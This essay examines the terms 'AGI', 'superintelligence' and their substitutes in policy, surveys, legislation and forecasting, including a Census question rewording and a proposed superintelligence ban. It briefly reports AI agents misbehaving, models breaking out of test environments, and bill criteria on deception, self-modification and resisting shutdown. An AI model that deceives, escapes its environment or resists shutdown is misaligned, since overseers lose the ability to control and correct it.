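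Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately explained what Trump meant. *ஏஐ-க்கு விடைகொடுத்து எஸ்ஐ-க்கு வரவேற்பா?*, a report in the Tamil newspaper Maalaimalar, notes that the SEC had published no proposal or statement and that the September order did not bind independent regulators.

Several conservatives objected. Townhall's *Trump Demands 'Super Intelligence' Mandate* (2026) quotes Brit Hume of Fox News, who replied that Trump was free to use his preferred name for the technology, as everyone else was to use the old one. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a former Republican congresswoman, responded by posting "Artificial Intelligence" several times in a row. Bream told a senator on her programme that "the questions are still the same" whatever people called it.

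A rule like this could make company filings harder to understand. Meta's 2026 annual report defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence. If a supermarket had to call its stock-ordering software "Super Intelligence", investors would see nearly the same term used for very different things. The SEC, which has punished firms for overstating their use of AI, would be requiring honest firms to use a grander name than they wanted.

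But a compulsory label might inflate share prices less than a voluntary one. Allbirds stood out when it announced its new name because few other shoe companies had "AI" in theirs. If every company that used AI had to call it "Super Intelligence", none would stand out for using the term.

### Who uses the new name?

On third-quarter earnings calls about a month after the order, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk said "super intelligence" instead of "AI", while the chief executives of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept "AI", according to a CNBC report described in Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*.

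24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft, Meta, and IBM swap "AI" for "SI"* (2026) gives a different impression of Microsoft. It repeats a Yahoo Finance social media post claiming that all three companies had replaced "AI" with "SI" in their earnings releases. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft's press office changed its wording and Nadella did not. The CNBC report is better evidence of what executives chose to say. Nothing in the post supports 24/7 Wall St.'s description of the change as "coordinated".

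Musk has gone furthest in changing the label. His company SpaceX, which now owns his AI business, reports a "Super Intelligence (SI)" segment. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Eyes SpaceX-Tesla Merger, Huang Pitches ‘Financeable’ Chips* puts the segment's revenue at $7.6 billion, more than that of the satellite internet service Starlink. The segment operates the chatbot Grok, but it also rents out computing capacity, and the new label doesn't change that business. The term doesn't seem to come naturally even to Musk, who corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event.

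Republican politicians have mostly ignored the change. The Washington Post found that only about one in 12 of their online posts about AI since the order used Trump's term. The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Bizarre Renaming Crusade Hits Humiliating Snag* contrasts this with "Gulf of America", which almost all of them adopted when Trump renamed the Gulf of Mexico. The difference may be because politicians seldom have to mention the gulf, whereas every week they discuss products, committees and laws with "AI" in their names.

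Trump has pressured people to use the new term. In October he said the White House considered anyone who used "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". Later that month, according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Sparks Backlash from Critics* (2026), he promised to ban the old term from "all relevant documents", though his order had already told agencies four weeks earlier to stop using it. When a reporter asked about AI, Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, replied, "We call it SI around here, remember?" Yet Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, used both terms in one post, and the menu on the White House web page for the order included "Lead the World in AI".

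Officials and economists have also been slow to switch. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that participants in hours of panel discussions at the Federal Reserve said "AI" 141 times and "SI" or "super intelligence" 25 times, or about 15 per cent of the combined total.

China still uses the term "AI". After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. China's wording avoids one possible confusion, but Chinese officials who read American documents still have to work out whether a "Super Intelligence" programme is an attempt to build machines that outthink people or an ordinary plan to install chatbots. Americans have the same difficulty with the Chinese term for AGI.

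### Reassurance or alarm?

No published poll seems to have tested whether the new name makes people feel better about the technology. Trump held online votes in which he asked his own followers only which name they preferred, and anyone could choose to take part.

Polls from around the time of the order measured attitudes to AI, so they show how much hostility the new name would have to overcome but not whether it has overcome any. In a Quinnipiac University survey of Americans from 24 to 27 September, after the UN speech but before the order, 25 per cent approved of Trump's handling of AI and 58 per cent disapproved, while 71 per cent were more likely to support candidates who wanted stricter safeguards. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported on 8 October that 64 per cent of respondents to a poll by the Associated Press and the research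 centre NORC thought that AI was developing too fast.

Experts quoted by the news agency AFP doubted that the new label would win over the public. eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026) cites Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, who thinks the White House is worried that a backlash could slow economic growth and let China take the lead. But many of the complaints are about data centres and jobs. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent opposed a new data centre in their community, and renaming AI "Super Intelligence" gives people who expect a data centre to raise their electricity bills no reason to welcome one.

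The government's new name could even alarm the public, because anyone who looks it up will soon find Bostrom's book and other warnings that superintelligence might escape human control.

Tom's Guide raises the opposite concern, that people will trust a chatbot too much. Someone who reads that a system is superintelligent may assume it knows better than they do and stop checking its answers. The term could frighten people who know the literature and reassure people who don't, so a poll's average might show no change.

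### The Census Bureau changes its question

The clearest numbers come from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the government did not design to test the effect of the name. Every two weeks, the survey asks about 200,000 businesses how they are doing. The full sample contains about 1.2 million businesses in six groups that take turns, so each business answers every 12 weeks and consecutive rounds have different respondents.

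One of the questions is whether the business used AI in the previous two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reproduces its successive versions:

- Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether the business had used "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" in producing goods or services.
- From 17 November 2025, it asked about AI in any of the business's functions, such as its accounts or marketing.
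- From 19 October 2026, it asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" in any of those functions.

The bureau attributes the latest change to Trump's order. Its examples now include "generative SI" for marketing and "virtual SI agents" for customer service. IBTimes UK gives the results for the last round with the old name and the first with the new one:

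| Answer | 5–18 October, "AI" | 19 October–1 November, "SI" | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 24.6% | 24.2% | −0.4 |
| No | 65.8% | 61.9% | −3.9 |
| Do not know | 9.6% | 13.9% | +4.3 |

The share of businesses that did not know whether they used the technology rose by nearly half, probably because some owners who would have said "no" to AI were puzzled by "Super Intelligence". A small builder who had never thought much about AI might wonder whether the new term covered his accounting software. Businesses that already used ChatGPT could recognise it from the note in brackets, which would explain why the share answering "yes" barely changed.

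A group called the AI Observatory cautioned in an analysis that the data files did not specify when the new wording began. But in its own description of the survey, which Willison quotes, the bureau dates the change to the round in which "do not know" answers jumped.

Chance is an unlikely explanation too. Suppose that only 20,000 of the 200,000 businesses answered in each round. For a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error for the change in "do not know" would be:

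**1.96 × √(0.096 × 0.904/20,000 + 0.139 × 0.861/20,000) ≈ 0.006**

That is 0.6 percentage points, far less than the observed 4.3. The real margin would be somewhat different because the number of answers differs and the bureau weights some businesses more than others.

But ruling out chance doesn't show that the name caused the change. A different group of businesses answered each time, and the second group might have contained more owners who were unsure. The bureau tries to make each group representative, so a difference this large would be surprising, though not impossible.

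The bureau also changed the examples in the question. The version it announced in December 2025 gave general examples of AI, such as machine learning and voice recognition, while the October 2026 version lists business uses, such as forecasting and pricing. If the bureau changed the label and the examples together, some owners may have been unsure whether their pricing software counted, and would have been just as unsure if the question had still said "AI".

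News could also have had an effect. By late October, Trump had spent weeks arguing about the name, and OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models after its agents misbehaved. Either might have made owners reconsider what counts as AI. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the new wording from the effects of everything else that happened in those two weeks.

Even if the new name did cause the whole increase, this would not be the label effect that critics of "AGI" and "superintelligence" usually have in mind. The owners became less sure what the question meant, but they don't seem to have become more excited or more frightened. A dull new name, such as "advanced decision software", might have confused just as many of them, in which case the cause was unfamiliarity rather than the word "super". The confusion would probably fade as owners got used to the name.

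When the bureau started asking about all business functions in November 2025, the share of businesses answering "yes" rose from about 10 per cent to about 18 per cent (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). That increase of about 8 points came from changing what the question covered. When the bureau later changed the name but kept the coverage the same, the share fell by 0.4 points.

Even this small fall is hard to interpret, because use of AI was growing. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows "yes" answers rising from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in the last round before the rename, about 0.3 points a round. At that rate, the next round would have been about 24.9 per cent, so the new wording might have hidden a little real growth. But results vary by a few tenths of a point between rounds anyway.

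The bureau has the data for some better tests. It could compare the answers businesses gave from 19 October with those the same businesses gave 12 weeks earlier, to see whether that group was already unusually unsure. It could also check whether more of them chose "do not know" on questions unrelated to AI. If they did, the name was probably not the cause. The most reliable test would be to assign the old and new wordings at random, but under Trump's order the bureau must stop using the old one.

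## What do these terms make easier to say, and would other words do better?

The Census Bureau was asking business owners about software that already exists, so it could have used almost any familiar name. A system that nobody has built is harder to talk about because there is no example to point to. The best defence of "AGI" and "superintelligence" starts from this difficulty. Forecasters can disagree usefully only if they have the same future event in mind. Officials planning for a machine that outthinks their own experts need a name for it, and a legislator who wants to ban one has to define what the ban covers.

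If critics stopped using these terms, the companies would go on using them. The preamble to a 2025 call for a prohibition, reproduced in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, describes building superintelligence in the coming decade as the "stated goal" of many leading AI companies. If critics stopped talking about that goal, the public would hear about it mainly from the people pursuing it.

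This argument shows that people need some shared wording, but not that they need these two terms. In 2023 hundreds of experts and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The organisation wanted to make such fears easier to voice and to show worried experts how many others shared them. The statement contains neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence". It didn't need them because it warned of a harm without asking anyone to stop building anything, whereas a prohibition has to specify which systems it covers.

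### The call for a prohibition on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 initial signatories, including Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The total later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

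The sentence does not define superintelligence, but the preamble describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". The current version of the press release on the institute's website, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), has "most cognitive tasks" instead. A system might beat everyone at law, programming, mathematics and most other mental work, but be hopeless at comedy and judging character. It would be superintelligent according to the press release but not the preamble. AI has improved so unevenly that a real system could fit only the press release's description for years.

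The signatories also had different things in mind. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, nobody could ever develop it controllably, as the statement requires, and the prohibition would be permanent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a requirement for adequate safety measures. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about companies that addict people to junk and make "zillions of dollars serving ads", and said that this was what those companies meant by "Superintelligence".

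A plain description could have replaced the name. "We call for a prohibition on the development of AI that can outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks" is only a little longer and would have removed the conflict between "most" and "essentially all". AFP's opening sentence left out the name and referred to AI "capable of outsmarting humans". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) used the name but had to explain it as AI "vastly more capable than humans", a much higher bar than AFP's phrase.

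The name was more useful outside the sentence, in headlines and the website's address, and it made the proposal easy to refer to later. In March 2026 the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted the statement in a draft bill to halt the construction of AI data centres, and that September Sanders proposed banning superintelligence itself. But the March draft also quoted the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause on AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4". That phrase needed no technical term, and readers could try GPT-4 for themselves. However, it didn't specify how to compare the power of two systems, and by 2026 it would have covered almost every leading model.

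A memorable name also makes it easy to overstate a finding. The institute's poll asked about "superhuman" AI, but the press release presented the 64 per cent result as a view about superintelligence. This probably did little harm, since the two terms are close. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further, claiming that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Only 5 per cent supported the fastest option, but someone can decline that option without having an opinion about a race.

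### What the Sanders–Casar bill would ban

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department sets safety rules. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), so developers would want to know exactly what they must not build.

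They would have found four definitions. One is in the sponsors' short summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and another is in their press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Casar gave a third in remarks quoted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*. The fourth is in a law firm's overview of AI bills, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The table applies each definition to Clerk, the imaginary office system that does most desk work better than a typical employee but worse than the best specialists.

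| Where the definition appears | What makes a system superintelligent | Would the bill ban Clerk? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors' summary | It matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains or tasks | Probably |
| Sponsors' press release | It exceeds people across most domains | Only if "people" means typical workers and desk work covers most domains |
| Casar's remarks | It is beyond human ability to control or turn off | No |
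| Crowell & Moring | It can speed up AI research, break into secure systems and keep running when someone tries to shut it down, among other criteria | Probably not |

Both of the sponsors' written definitions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity, which Clerk is not. But the broad wording in the summary is close to many definitions of AGI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that "superintelligence" generally means something beyond AGI. Under the summary's wording, the ban on superintelligence would therefore cover what most people in the field would call AGI, and the new agency would supervise its destruction. Anyone who agreed with Greg Brockman that AGI had arrived might conclude that this would include OpenAI's latest model.

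Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Crowell & Moring's list is closer to these characteristics than to the sponsors' definitions, so the firm may have merged the two. The characteristics are more useful to a regulator than the term "superintelligence", because testers can check whether a model helps with weapons design without first deciding whether it is smarter than humanity.

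Legislators can also set a threshold based on the amount of computing used to train a system:

**training operations = number of chips × operations per chip per second × training time in seconds**

A company that trains a model for 90 days on 20,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, uses about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that the Sanders–Casar pause applies above 10²⁵ operations, so the pause would cover this model. Congress Docket reports that the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, another Senate bill, sets its limit for "advanced" AI at 10²⁶, so that bill would not cover it. Two inspectors with the company's records would agree on both answers, but no definition in the table would ensure such agreement. However, the number of operations measures the computing used to train a model rather than what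 the model can do, and better methods keep getting more ability out of the same computing. The Risk Evaluation Act allows for this by letting the secretary of energy propose a new definition for Congress to approve.

The bill's operative parts could therefore work without the word "superintelligence", for instance by referring to "prohibited systems" and listing the tests. Other proposals already do something similar. Crowell & Moring describes a bipartisan FRONTIER Act that would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a frontier model (one of the most advanced systems) if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems.

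For Sanders and Casar, the name is useful mainly in the bill's title, where it shows voters what the sponsors fear. Even there it could mislead, because the day before they introduced the bill, Trump had told the UN that American documents would call all AI "Super Intelligence". A voter who followed the president's usage could reasonably think the two men wanted to ban chatbots. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

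### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a warning that mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. By 2 August it had 1,324 signatories, including Dario Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it.

The letter says that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and warns that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control. It describes what Good called an intelligence explosion, but doesn't use the term. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

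The letter's plain wording seems to have helped people agree. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, credits it with separating preparation from action, avoiding terms such as "pause" and "shutdown", and not spelling out the worst dangers. The signatories whose comments he collected held very different views. One OpenAI employee opposes stopping and looks forward to a "pantheon of artificial superintelligences", while another, Micah Carroll, thinks the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. They would probably not have agreed on a sentence calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. But preparing to slow down is also much easier to accept than a prohibition, so the breadth of support does not show how much the wording contributed.

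The letter avoids "AGI" but is still vague. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, objected that it soft-pedalled the risks. He wrote that a reader could take "emerging risks" to mean models that sometimes break out of their test environments, while a signatory might mean machines that replace humanity. thezvi replied that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and that this was the right choice. The letter therefore gives a false impression of consensus, as critics say "AGI" does, but its supporters regard this as necessary to get enough signatures. Such vagueness is acceptable in a request to start preparing, but it would not be in the rules themselves, because somebody would eventually have to decide which risks justified slowing down.

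"Automated AI research" still describes the danger better than "superintelligence" would have. A company can measure how much of its research AI carries out and notice if that share rises quickly, whereas nobody can measure how close a system is to outthinking everyone at everything.

### Three dates for AGI

Forecasts from mid-2026 gave widely different dates for different events with similar names. In July, Metaculus forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. A newspaper could use any of these dates in a headline about when AGI will arrive.

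| Forecast | Date | What has to happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | August 2028 | One system passes a text-only Turing test, works out what ambiguous sentences mean, does well on a school mathematics exam and learns to explore an old Atari game |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | October 2032 | One system passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, does well on exams in many subjects, solves programming problems and assembles a model car |
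| Forecasting Research Institute, "AGI" | 2050 | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical |

(In a Turing test, judges question a machine and a person and try to tell which is which.)

The institute's definition is the most demanding for office work, because a single occupation in which the best tenth of professionals still beat AI would delay the date. But it doesn't require a robot, so a system that surpassed nearly every lawyer, accountant and scientist but couldn't handle physical objects would meet the institute's definition and fail Metaculus's test with the model car.

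The institute's date also depends on a condition that people easily drop. Its experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80 per cent, and 2050 is the midpoint only for the cases in which it arrives by then. Roughly speaking, the chance that AGI exists by 2050 is therefore:

**0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4**

The experts think it more likely than not that AGI, as they define it, will not exist in 2050. This is approximate because it combines the median answers to two questions, which does not exactly reproduce any one expert's view.

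Definitions explain only part of the gap. The institute also asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, and their median was 2047. Changing the group while keeping the definition therefore moved the date by three years. Changing the definition on Metaculus, where many of the same people answer both questions, moved it by about four. The remaining 18 years between October 2032 and 2050 combine a different definition, different forecasters and the condition about 2100, and nobody can separate their effects without asking both groups the same question.

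Precise tests have problems too, because a test written years in advance can end up measuring whether anyone still runs it. Metaculus's forecast for weakly general AI was once March 2026. That date passed and the forecast moved to 2028, although AI had become far more capable in the meantime. This may be partly because the test requires a system that trained on fewer than ten of the school mathematics exams, whereas today's models learn from much of the internet.

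### Attempts to make AGI measurable

Some researchers have kept the term "AGI" and tried to define it better. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rated a system's breadth and skill separately. A "Competent" system performs at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. "Emerging", the level below "Competent", is for systems that match or slightly surpass an unskilled person. A system counts as "Competent AGI" if it reaches the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks.

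This removes a lot of confusion. Two people who disagree about whether Clerk is AGI might both accept that it is Competent at bookkeeping but not yet Expert. But Morris and colleagues did not fix the list of tasks, so people could still disagree about whether Clerk can do most of them. Their scale also gave companies a way to use the term earlier, because it classified the ChatGPT of 2023 as "Emerging AGI", which an advertiser could shorten to "AGI".

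*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, including mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, vision, speed and long-term memory. The abilities come from a theory that psychologists use to design intelligence tests. Each is worth up to 10 points, for a total of 100. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 a little under 60.

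The separate scores show researchers where a system falls short, as when GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The total is easier to misuse. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in memory storage would score 90 per cent, yet it would forget everything it learned on the job. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this themselves. A percentage also suggests a finish line at 100 and lets people describe a rival as "ahead" by three points. Anyone who doubts that intelligence tests capture human ability will have the same doubt about using them for AI, and may also question the choice to weight the abilities equally.

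### Other names for the same worry

Amodei's "powerful AI" has a fuller definition than any other term in this group, but readers may not realize from the name that it has one. In the Future of Life Institute's press release, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that many people want "powerful AI tools" for science and medicine, which he contrasted with smarter-than-human AI. Amodei uses almost the same phrase for the AI that worries him. A politician who promised to support powerful AI in Aguirre's sense could therefore seem to endorse the kind of AI that Aguirre wants to stop.

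"Transformative AI" is defined only by its effect on society, so the term is of little use to a regulator, who has to decide about a model before that effect occurs. It is also hard to apply to a single system, since the same model might transform an economy that adopted it but not one that didn't.

Garrison Lovely's book *Obsolete* proposes the most unusual substitute for "AGI". Lovely thinks that "AGI" wrongly focuses on whether a machine thinks like a human, and that people have abused the term so much that it is no longer useful. He prefers "Obsoleting Machine", meaning a machine that would produce labour. It could join a team indefinitely, do a job from start to finish, and leave people employed only where customers preferred a human or the law protected the job. He calls the industry's attempt to build one the "Obsoleting Project".

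Few companies will advertise a product as an "Obsoleting Machine", though the idea could appeal to investors who want a business with no wage bill. The term also makes the stakes clear to office workers to whom "general intelligence" means little. But it is one-sided, because someone who expects AI to create as many jobs as it removes would have to dispute the name before discussing the evidence. It also has a very definite finish line, because Lovely stresses how different automating 99.9 per cent of a process can be from automating all of it. And it leaves out some of the dangers that worry Sanders, since a system could help to build a biological weapon without being able to do anyone's whole job.

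A named capability threshold describes one ability rather than a whole mind. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if, roughly, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Biological weapons and AI research can have their own thresholds, so no single one marks the end of a race. But the company that writes a threshold usually also decides whether its model has crossed it, and a dangerous-sounding level can advertise the model's capabilities.

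| Term | Precision | Ease of use | Implied finish line | Openness to marketing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levels of AGI | Moderate, because the tasks are open | Moderate | Several, with "Superhuman" at the top | High, since low levels still include "AGI" |
| AGI score | High | Good for the total, poor for the ten parts | Strong, at 100 per cent | High |
| Powerful AI | Detailed, but without an agreed test | Easy to say and easy to misunderstand | Moderate | High, because "powerful" suits any product |
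| Transformative AI | Low until after the event | Moderate | Weak | Moderate |
| Obsoleting Machine | Moderate | Memorable, but needs explaining | Strong | Low with the public |
| Capability thresholds | High, if outsiders can run the test | Poor, because there are many | Weak | Moderate |

These are judgements rather than measurements, and someone with different priorities could judge several differently. No term does well in every column. What makes a term catchy also makes it easy to use in advertising, and the precise terms are tedious to say.

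### Does a new word stay clean?

The psychologist Steven Pinker described a "euphemism treadmill", in which a polite new word for something people dislike picks up the old word's associations and then needs replacing too. Something similar could happen to any substitute for "AGI", because many of that term's associations come from the idea of machines that replace or outthink people.

The letter deliberately used "pacing" instead of "slowdown", but about a day later Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories wanted help with "an AI slowdown plan". This was not unfair, since the letter does ask for the means to slow down. thezvi complained that many opponents ignored the distinction between preparing to slow down and doing it. Sympathetic readers may understand a carefully chosen term as intended, but other people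 won't necessarily use it.

"Transformative AI" has kept its meaning fairly well since 2016, perhaps only because few people outside research and philanthropy use it. If it appeared in earnings releases as often as "AI" does, companies would presumably start calling their own products transformative AI. Terms tied to a number or a test are the most likely to keep their meaning. Marketers can call almost any product "superintelligent", but they can't change whether a training run used more than 10²⁵ operations. A company can still try to game such a limit, for example by stopping a training run just below it, and legislators would then have to change the rule.

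### Which term for which purpose

Thresholds are the best choice for a law, because a court can apply a list of dangerous abilities or an amount of computing. The list will need updating, and the law should provide for that. A campaigner who wants to warn the public can usually leave out the technical name and describe either the harm, as the extinction statement did, or the development to watch for, as "Pacing the Frontier" did with automated AI research.

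Forecasters should state the full test along with the date. "AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every office job" takes longer to say than "AGI", but a reader who sees it beside a date of 2050 will not mistake it for a chatbot that can explore an Atari game. "Transformative AI" suits forecasts of economic growth and decisions about philanthropy, where the size of the effect matters. Researchers can compare models using levels or the ten separate scores, preferably without adding the scores up. Lovely's term is most useful in an argument about jobs.

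"Superintelligence" is still the best word for Bostrom's subject, a machine that outthinks the best humans at nearly everything, because the arguments about losing control of such a machine depend on that ability. The word is much less useful when a senator applies it to systems that only match people, or a president applies it to all software that makes predictions. "AGI" is hard to avoid when describing what companies say they are building, since OpenAI's Charter uses the term and investors and reporters repeat it. Writers who use it for that purpose should say whose definition they are using.
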